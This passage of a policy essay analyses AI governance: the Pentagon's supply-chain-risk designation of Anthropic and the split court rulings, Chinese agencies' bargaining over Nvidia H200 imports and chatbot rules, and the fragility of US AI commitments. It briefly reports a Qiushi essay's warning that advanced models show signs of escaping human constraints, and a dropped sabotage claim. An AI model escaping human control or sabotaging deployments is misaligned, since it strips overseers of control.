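| | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
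| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

A designation bars the company from supplying covered systems, directly or through another contractor. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in April that the designation stopped contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

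Cautious contractors may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised them to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Before the courts intervened, more than 100 business customers had already told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

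### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and both announcements in March, and ruled against the government in August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, which violated the Fifth. She also found that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on contract terms.

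The government had little evidence. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated one working day after Hegseth announced the decision. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

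The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Lin objected to the much broader penalties, which she thought officials had designed to make an example of the company.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

The appeals court reached the opposite result under the broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, did not think the law required a bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using old versions for ever. The majority also held that any error in failing to give notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since put its case to Hegseth and failed to persuade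 him.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate deception, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage", and that it therefore did not cover a contractor that honestly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The statutory definitions differ, so the two courts could disagree about the statutes without contradicting each other, but their disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. In an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, that the Pentagon kept offering it work, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. In reply to a similar argument, Lin said that nobody in the government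 had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and that Michael's memo listed Anthropic's hostility in the press among the factors that had raised the risk.

The majority's timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon would not have acted without the refusal, but it doesn't show that refusing privately would have brought the same punishment. Other AI companies need to know whether refusing was enough, because if it was, any company that sets conditions is at risk. If the publicity mattered, a company might keep its limits by not discussing them publicly.

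Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would not by itself lift the designation made under the 2018 law. The court refused to suspend that designation in April, MeriTalk reported.

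### Which agencies kept using Anthropic's models

At first the government behaved much like a single actor. Eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most within hours of Trump's order. Five others, including NASA, took partial or temporary steps.

Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, on 7 April. Ten days later White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Lin cites press reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it.

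The agencies may not have been disobeying orders, since Lin had suspended Trump's order on 26 March and the Pentagon's 180 days for removing Anthropic's products had not run out. But they wanted the model, which is hard to reconcile with a government that believed the model's maker might sabotage it.

The Pentagon also showed signs of internal division. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government was negotiating with Anthropic and punishing it through separate processes.

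However, a united government might have deliberately threatened and punished Anthropic while still negotiating with it, both to get Claude without conditions and to show other suppliers the consequences of setting them. Hegseth threatened either to ban the company or to compel it to supply Claude. These threats seem contradictory if he feared sabotage, but they make sense as ways to get his terms. The record is therefore stronger evidence against the government's stated reason, fear of sabotage, than it is evidence that the government was divided.

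### Rivals took the work while their staff backed Anthropic

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI said it had agreed to as "safety theater".

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity. Thirty-eight people at AI companies made a similar argument in California, warning that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing dangerous uses of AI. There is no sign that the employees' support for Anthropic changed OpenAI's contract, so a model of OpenAI as a single profit-seeking owner would have predicted what it did.

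Four technology trade associations also supported Anthropic because their members feared the same treatment. One of them, CCIA, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Thayer wrote the only outside brief for the government listed on the docket.

Treating the US government and its AI companies as one player predicted the military's supply of AI fairly well, since the Pentagon wanted AI on its own terms and quickly found a company to provide it. The assumption predicted Anthropic's behavior poorly, because the company refused the government's priorities and then fought it in court for most of a year. A government can treat its companies as a single supplier only while one can replace another, and officials went back to Anthropic when it had a model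 that agencies particularly wanted.

### Weakening a leading developer

A country whose military shuts out one of its best developers may lose ground to its rivals. Suppose America's best developer has a capability of 100, its second-best has 95, and the best foreign developer has 85. If the American military can't use the best American developer, its lead falls from 15 to 10, although the country as a whole is no less capable.

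The effect on safety depends on which domestic company is ahead. In Armstrong et al.'s model, a leader takes less care when its closest rival catches up, so lost sales would make the race more dangerous if they slowed the leader and less dangerous if they slowed a company that was already behind.

The damage to Anthropic seems small so far. It told the California court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but Lin suspended most of them within a month. Anthropic's record share sale came less than two months after it lost in the appeals court. Neither the designation nor the lawsuits appear to have changed the speed of its research.

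### Pushing every developer towards military terms

The designation may matter more to companies that have not yet refused anything. In an invented example, two companies each value their limits on military use at 3 and their military business at 2. If only one accepts the Pentagon's terms, it also takes over the other's military business. If both refuse, the Pentagon has nobody else to buy from and accepts their limits. A designation costs a company 4 in lost business elsewhere.

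| One company's payoff | Rival accepts | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the Pentagon's terms | 2 | 4 |
| Refuses, and at worst loses the contract | 3 | 5 |
| Refuses, and is designated if it refuses alone | −1 | 5 |

If the Pentagon only responds to a refusal by buying elsewhere, each company keeps its limits whatever the other does. The threat of designation makes refusing a strategic complement, meaning that each company wants to refuse only if its rival does. Refusing is then worthwhile only if a company is at least 75 per cent sure that its rival will refuse too. Google and OpenAI employees had warned of this danger in their February letter about military contracts.

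Anthropic refused alone, although the penalties it feared were at least 20 times the $100 million a year it could earn from its Pentagon agreement. It must have valued its limits very highly or doubted that the penalties would last. In the example, a company should refuse alone if it thinks the designation has less than a 25 per cent chance of surviving in court. The appeals ruling raises that chance for the next company, which will probably find it harder to refuse.

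The Pentagon could eventually apply the same pressure to the speed of development. Neither court considered a pause in training, which is quite different from a ban on autonomous weapons. But the majority held that the military needs new versions of the models it uses, and Hegseth had threatened to compel supply. A foreign government deciding whether to trust a promise by Anthropic to slow down would have to consider whether the Pentagon would let the company do so.

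## China's ministries, provinces and firms

China's firms and government agencies do not always pursue the same goals, though China might seem to fit the single-actor assumption better than the United States does. One party rules, its leader faces neither competitive elections nor courts that can overrule him, and Chinese AI companies have much less freedom than Anthropic to refuse their government. But in the first half of 2026, Chinese government agencies kept out Nvidia H200 chips that about ten Chinese firms wanted and had American permission to buy.

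### Bargaining beneath the leadership

In 1988 the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found much more negotiation in Chinese policymaking than the image of a disciplined party suggests. They argued that bargaining among ministries, provinces and firms beneath the central leadership shapes policy, a view called fragmented authoritarianism. Mertha (2009) explains in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* that the agencies and regions that enforce a central policy bend it towards their own goals, and that the policy itself comes to include their interests, so change tends to be gradual.

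Mertha added that outsiders such as journalists and campaigners could join the bargaining by changing how officials described an issue. Supporters of a dam near Dujiangyan, an irrigation system more than 2,000 years old, presented it as economic development. Once opponents shifted the argument to China's cultural heritage, the Cultural Relics Bureau had a legitimate reason to join in. An AI chip can likewise be described as a security risk, an industrial input or an item in a trade deal, and each description brings in different agencies.

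International relations scholars still mostly treat China as a coherent state, and an interview in CKGSB's *A Political Give and Take* describes a "massive gap" between their work and that of specialists on China's domestic politics. Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012, may have narrowed this gap by centralising power. Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, tested this on military-civil fusion, a policy of sharing technology between the armed forces and civilian industry. Xi's predecessor had failed to create a body to coordinate the two, but Xi created a commission in 2017 and chaired it himself.

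Lim could not tell whether the old bargaining had ended. The planning agency, the military and the body that supervises state-owned companies still seemed to want different things, and about a dozen defence conglomerates each dominated their own industry. He recommended adding hierarchy to the theory instead of abandoning it. But his evidence covers only one policy up to 2021, and Xi has tightened his control since then.

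In her 2024 book *High Wire*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that Chinese regulators often do little about a problem until top leaders show concern, then crack down together, and relax once the economic damage becomes obvious. If she is right, Chinese policy can swing sharply even when every official is trying to obey.

### Who has a say over AI

The following table simplifies the interests of the main national bodies. Individual officials may disagree with their own agency, as Kennedy's advisers did.

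| Body | What it mainly wants from AI |
|---|---|
| Party leadership and its commissions | Political control, national strength and independence from foreign technology |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Control of online content and secure data |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency | Chinese suppliers that can replace foreign ones |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Growth for chipmakers and for the firms that use chips |
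| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research progress |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Enforcement of competition law |
| Ministries of commerce and foreign affairs | Workable relations with trading partners |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses of AI and suppliers it can trust |

The Cyberspace Administration of China is also the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, which gives it more influence than an ordinary regulator. The army answers to the party's Central Military Commission, so ministries have little power over it.

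Provinces want investment, tax revenue and favourable attention from the leadership. In July 2025 Xi asked in a speech whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. All three were national priorities, so the provinces were not defying him by pursuing them. But each province gains from having its own data centres even if the country needs fewer. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, has said some computing centres are partly idle. A central order to build AI infrastructure can therefore produce too much of it in the wrong places.

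Chinese AI firms compete fiercely and make money in different ways. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin reports that MiniMax earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, while Z.ai earns over 60 per cent from installing models on business customers' own computers. Alibaba gives its models away to attract customers to its cloud service, and its staff disagree about whether to continue. Graylin argues that China's success with freely downloadable models came from these commercial choices rather than a national plan. He says government officials knew little about what the AI company DeepSeek had achieved until its models became famous in January 2025. He adds that the state can still direct firms when officials think something important is at stake, and that it recently pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

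### Three agencies against the H20

In April 2025, just after the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Jensen Huang and told him that China welcomed American companies, including Nvidia, Fortune reported. The United States reversed the restriction in July. By August, Chinese regulators were telling companies not to buy the chip.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, helped provoke Chinese action against Nvidia's H20 chip when he said on television on 15 July that the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Fudzilla's *China turns off Nvidia over loudmouth US trade chief* (2025), which retells a *Financial Times* report, says senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that three bodies then acted against the H20.

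The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told large firms, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop ordering the chip until it had finished a security review. The firms complied because the CAC could impose heavy fines, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. The CAC also summoned Nvidia to answer claims, which Nvidia denied, that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. The industry ministry privately repeated the CAC's warnings, and the National Development and Reform Commission asked firms to avoid all Nvidia chips. The commerce and foreign ministries, which were negotiating over trade at the time, were friendlier to Nvidia.

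China's guidance to firms against using Nvidia's H20 chips was strongest for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). All of the guidance was informal. Informal guidance is common in China and lets officials change their minds without publicly reversing a decision.

Lutnick's remarks probably strengthened the agencies that already opposed the purchases, rather than changing what any agency wanted. The NDRC had promoted Chinese chips for years, and a person close to the regulators said the remarks gave "the coalition one more reason" to push them. The defence ministry in the earlier example similarly gains influence whenever a rival announces a better AI system. Chinese firms also needed the H20 less by then, because they had tested Huawei's and Cambricon's chips during the American ban.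 A single planner might therefore have rejected the H20 too.

### An antitrust ruling during trade talks

On 15 September 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law. The case concerned Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC the next day that the headline had appeared late in the morning, London time, and that the Americans had told the Chinese delegation they were disappointed. He said he wasn't sure whether the Chinese negotiators had known about the ruling at first (interview summarised in Telecom Live, *Expressed dismay to China over Nvidia ruling*).

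If the Chinese delegation hadn't known about the ruling, the regulator may have published it without considering the talks. But a negotiator has good reason to look surprised by a threat his own side has just made, because he can then offer to help remove it. The leadership could also have timed the ruling to put pressure on the Americans and deliberately not told its delegation. Bessent was guessing what the delegation knew, so his remark is only weak evidence of poor coordination. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman's statement that he was "not aware" that anyone had told firms to avoid the H20 is also weak evidence, because spokesmen often say this about things they do not want to discuss.

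### From two million orders to a few small deliveries

When President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Chinese officials held emergency meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they needed, Liu reported in *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies*. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, and Chinese chipmakers had nothing to match it. According to Geopolitechs, the NDRC and the industry ministry called the firms in. Officials were considering a quota that would tie each firm's H200 purchases to the number of Chinese chips it bought.

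A consultant quoted by Geopolitechs estimated that China's cloud companies needed at least 4 million AI processors, while Cambricon had shipped only 70,000 to 80,000 chips in 2025. He thought Chinese chipmakers would have plenty of room to grow in the short term even if H200s arrived, but that China might depend more on Nvidia's software in the long term.

*Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's study of Chinese commentary, describes several arguments that opponents made. The American government had cut off the H20 without warning and could do so again. Imports might take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those companies needed experience, and foreign chips might contain hidden controls. The more code programmers wrote for Nvidia's software, the harder it would be to switch later.

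Chinese policy changed several times in January 2026. Customs officers told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Officials told some firms they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university laboratories, according to Liu's *China Restricts Nvidia Chip Purchases to Special Circumstances*. During a visit by Huang at the end of the month, the government approved more than 400,000 chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent (TRT World, *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy*, 2026). The industry and commerce ministries also approved purchases by DeepSeek while the NDRC was still working out the conditions, according to Ground News' *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* (2026).

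These approvals did not lead to deliveries. In April Lutnick told a Senate committee that China had not yet bought any H200s. He said he understood that Chinese cloud companies wanted them but that the "Chinese central government has not let them" (The Star, *China bought zero H200 chips 'as of today', says Lutnick*). Lutnick had a reason to blame the Chinese government, because senators were accusing him of helping China's military. American security reviews had also delayed some exports (MERICS, *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*). Still, the customs order and the later rationing support his claim that the central government was holding back purchases.

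In July Chinese officials planned to let the biggest AI firms buy fewer than 200,000 Nvidia H200 chips between them. The firms could use the chips only to train models on public data (Trivium China, *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August. The NDRC had to approve each purchase, and regulators told firms they could use more of the chips in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border but has little spare power or data-centre space (Goel, *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, 2026).

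| H200 chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese firms by January 2026 | More than 2 million |
| Allowed under American licences, if ten firms each bought the maximum of 75,000 | 750,000 |
| Approved by Chinese officials in January for three firms | More than 400,000 |
| Planned Chinese limit in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| Delivered to each of several large firms by early November | About 10,000 |

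The chips were held up in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had still not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but was no longer shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Chinese restrictions may not be the only cause, since her statement came days after Huang's resignation and one day after the American government issued new export rules (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

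### A careful planner or a reluctant agency

A single planner who wanted both better AI and independence from American suppliers might well have chosen to ration the H200. Trivium China calls the July limit a "just enough" policy, under which Chinese laboratories could keep training advanced models, Chinese chipmakers would keep the market for running those models, and Trump could claim a success.

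The changes in January are harder to explain as the decisions of a single planner. It would be odd for a planner to bar a chip at the border and approve 400,000 of them in the same month, though it might have been gathering information from the firms or bargaining with Washington. Two ministries also gave DeepSeek approval before a third had set the terms, which suggests that the agencies had not agreed on a policy. Nobody outside the government knows what Xi wanted, or whether he had decided.

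Several agencies could produce a small ration without planning it. Suppose four agencies would accept at most 20,000, 200,000, 400,000 and 1 million imported chips, and any of them can block a shipment. The country then imports 20,000. Imports stay at that level if firms persuade the three more willing agencies to double their limits, but rise fivefold if firms persuade only the most reluctant agency to accept 100,000.

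A modeller could treat China's government as a single actor with the preferences of its most reluctant agency. That would work for chip imports as long as the same agency remained the most reluctant and the leader did not overrule it, but not for decisions that agency cannot veto, such as how much to spend on research.

The restrictions have probably slowed Chinese AI companies for now. By late October the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered, as substitutes, more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules allowed. Over several years, the restrictions could have the opposite effect if guaranteed customers help Huawei and Cambricon make much better chips.

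Abraham, Kavner and Moon's assumption that companies follow their government's priorities fits this case fairly well. The large firms wanted far more chips than they received, and some buyers used intermediaries, but nobody built a large data centre on the mainland in open defiance of the NDRC. A model based on what the firms wanted would have predicted a faster race than their government allowed. Treating the Chinese state as the player could reproduce the slower race, but only if the model gave the state a strong preference for self-reliance as well as for winning.

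### How a draft rule on chatbots became weaker

Chinese officials also bargain when they write rules for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and invited comments for a month. The final version came out in July and took effect on 15 August.

| | April draft | Final version |
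|---|---|---|
| Research that does not serve the public | No explicit exemption | Explicitly exempt |
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make it more so |
| What the AI produces | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| If the AI produces banned content | Retrain it within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
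| Fines under the measures themselves | Up to 100,000 yuan | None, though other laws may impose them |

The draft's accuracy requirements were nearly impossible to meet, because no company could promise that a chatbot would never make a mistake. Both versions required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content calling for the overthrow of the state. The CAC thus kept the political controls it cared about most, while companies got room to develop their products.

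The theory of fragmented authoritarianism offers a simple explanation. The CAC issued the draft alone but issued the final version with six other bodies. These included the NDRC and the ministries of science and industry, which all want the AI industry to grow. The final version also adds passages that encourage innovation in algorithms and chips.

However, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, met between the two versions, on 28 April, and called for developing artificial general intelligence, with attention to its risks. The CAC may have softened its draft because the leadership had signalled what it wanted. We can't tell from the two texts, because they don't record who asked for each change. Both explanations are compatible with the process described by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He writes that proposals for AI rules pass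 through the leadership's ideology, a debate among scholars, journalists and companies, and the party and state bureaucracies.

A one-player model whose player wanted both political control and a strong AI industry would have predicted the final version quite well, but the draft less well. A foreign analyst who read only the April draft might have concluded that the Chinese government was ready to hold its AI companies back. The softer final text appeared three months later, and by the end of August, Baidu and several other companies had opened their chatbots to the general public.

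Zhang argues in a separate article that China's AI rules have been less strict than they look and have partly served to show companies that the state supports them. She warns that regulation could fall behind the technology as a result, leading to accidents. The 2023 measures exempt research, so they don't cover a dangerous experimental model if the company never offers it to the public.

### The planned AI law and the *Qiushi* essay

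A broader law could close that gap. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. On 3 November 2026 the NDRC said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That might include training, but the NDRC cannot pass a law, and the changes to the CAC's draft in 2023 are a reason to expect changes to any draft law.

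The same month, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, ran an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

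The essay is good evidence that party members can now discuss loss of control openly, since *Qiushi*'s editors are unlikely to have published something they thought the leadership opposed. It doesn't show that the leadership has adopted the view. The journal publishes Xi's speeches, which officials treat as instructions, but it also publishes essays that have much less authority. The essay may also have had a diplomatic purpose, because a warning about shared dangers helps make the case for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Xi had launched in July.

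The essay should therefore raise a modeller's estimate of the Chinese government's C only slightly, just as a public warning from an American chief executive is weak evidence of how that company will act. Even if the essay's view prevailed among party theorists, the NDRC could still want Chinese firms to catch up as fast as Chinese chips allowed. A law that let regulators delay dangerous training runs would be much stronger evidence, especially if the NDRC had agreed to it.

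## American AI commitments from one administration to the next

An American president can promise to slow AI development but cannot make the next president keep the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which the other side has little reason to rely on a promise because its maker or a successor can cancel it without penalty. The problem is severe for states because the successor may have opposed the promise from the start.

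The rival with C = 4 in the earlier example would pause only if it thought the other side's promise had at least a 31 per cent chance of lasting. Suppose an American pause has to last through two presidential elections, and each has an even chance of bringing in a party that would cancel it. The promise survives both with probability 0.5², or 25 per cent, so the rival races. If cancelling also took an act of Congress, and a new president who wanted to cancel the pause had the votes one time in five, the probability would rise to 0.9², or 81 per cent.

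### When new leaders change foreign policy

Other countries can discourage broken promises by punishing whoever breaks them. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) compares penalties aimed at a state with penalties aimed at its leader. In its example, two states each get a payoff of 3 in each period when both cooperate and 2 when neither does. A state that cheats a cooperating partner gets 4, and the partner gets 1.

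If cheating ends cooperation for ever, a state resists the temptation only if it values next period's payoff at half of today's or more. Now suppose the partner refuses to cooperate only while the leader who cheated stays in office. Voters can restore cooperation by removing that leader. If δ is the value of next period's payoff relative to today's, they will do so when removal costs no more than δ/(1 − δ). A leader who expects this, and who values each period in office at Ψ, cooperates when

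δ ≥ 1/(1 + Ψ).

If Ψ is 10, δ can be as low as 0.09. That figure makes the result look a little better than it is, because at such a low δ voters would remove the leader only if they lost 0.1 or less by doing so.

Some governments seem to aim penalties at leaders. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after King Hussein failed to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in 1999, they quickly offered his son money and trade, though the son changed little in Jordan's policy.

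The theory fits AI commitments less well. McGillivray and Smith assume that everyone in a country ranks outcomes the same way, so in their model a successor has no reason to dislike the bargain itself. The penalty also does not deter a president in the last months of a final term, who will soon leave office anyway and whose successor will start with a clean record.

Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll dropped the assumption of shared preferences in a 2015 study of voting at the United Nations. They found that a new leader changed a country's votes mainly if the leader drew support from different groups than the predecessor had, and mainly outside democracies. Smith (2016) similarly found in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly* that turnover realigned votes most in non-democracies whose leaders depended on few people.

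*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the work to alliances, trade and sanctions. It examined changes of leader from 1918 to 2018 and found that democracies had more consistent foreign policies than non-democracies, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. Leeds and Mattes attribute this to democratic rules for choosing leaders and making policy, which give a new leader less reason and less opportunity to change course. Leeds thought Brexit and Donald Trump's first term might be exceptions, and that polarisation might weaken the pattern in future.

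This evidence is reassuring about old policies with many supporters, such as alliances. But the American AI commitments of 2023 and 2024 were new, and Congress had written almost none of them into law.

### Five commitments after January 2025

Trump succeeded Joe Biden on 20 January 2025. The table follows five commitments that Biden's administration made.

| Commitment | Legal form | What it took to cancel | Position in December 2026 |
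|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Presidential order | A signature | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Office in the Commerce Department that no law required | A decision by the commerce secretary | Alive under a new name |
| Summit declarations, 2023 and 2024 | Non-binding statements | Nothing | Never formally withdrawn, but with little influence |
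| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Non-binding statement by two leaders | Nothing | No announced withdrawal by either side |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Commerce Department regulation | An announcement, then a new regulation | Never enforced, and formally ended in November 2026 |

Biden's executive order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office. The repeal did him no harm at home, because the Republican platform had promised it six months earlier, and it lost him nothing abroad, because no foreign government had given anything in return for the order. The American suspension of the affiliates rule has lasted longer, probably because ending it would put China's concessions at risk.

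The revocation is close to the best test of the single-actor assumption, because the leader changed while the outside situation stayed the same. AI was no safer on 20 January than the day before, so anyone modelling the United States as one player with stable goals would have expected the order to stay in place.

The same model better explains what happened next. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order of his own, asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking ability. The president was the same and the danger had grown, so the change looks like a rational response to new information.

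The new policy is as easy to cancel as the old one, and whoever takes office in January 2029 could end all of it on the first day. The 30-day review is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In late September six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary too. Trump then set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

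The diffusion rule had even less time to gather supporters. Commerce published it five days before Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before then Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal took another 18 months and made little difference.

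The AI Safety Institute, which had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, survived the change of administration. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". A new government may find an existing office's staff, skills and working relationships useful, and the new name let Trump's officials treat this one as their own. In 2026 members of Congress proposed a bill that, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would also have CAISI monitor how far AI systems can develop their successors.

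The summit declarations lost influence, though no one cancelled them. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but declined to sign the new statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. Turnover in Washington was part of the reason, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the focus of the international meetings also moved from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

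The statement on nuclear weapons is an exception because it has apparently survived. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress wrote a similar American policy into the annual defence law a month later. The promise was easy to keep because no president wants to hand that decision to a machine. Its survival is very weak evidence that a promise to slow down would last, since slowing down would require each side to give something up every month.

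### State laws and the attempts to override them

A president cannot revoke a state law. California passed its frontier-safety law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state can also fine a company for breaking its own framework. A company can still change its framework, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but it must publish its reasons. New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own.

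Attempts to override such laws have grown steadily narrower.

- In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1.
- In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which needed no vote in Congress but left the laws in force unless a judge agreed.
- In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.
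- Seven weeks later they introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which reduced the override to three functions, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains.
- By December Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, and Obernolte was not formally backing it.

The bill lost supporters because of the override. Bullock thought the June draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its override made it harmful on balance. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter urging the Senate not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

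State laws have therefore survived the change of president better than almost anything Biden did. However, they mostly require companies to disclose risks and plans, which is much less than a pause would require, and a state can't negotiate a treaty with China. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), who sponsored such laws, wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

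### Congress as a veto player

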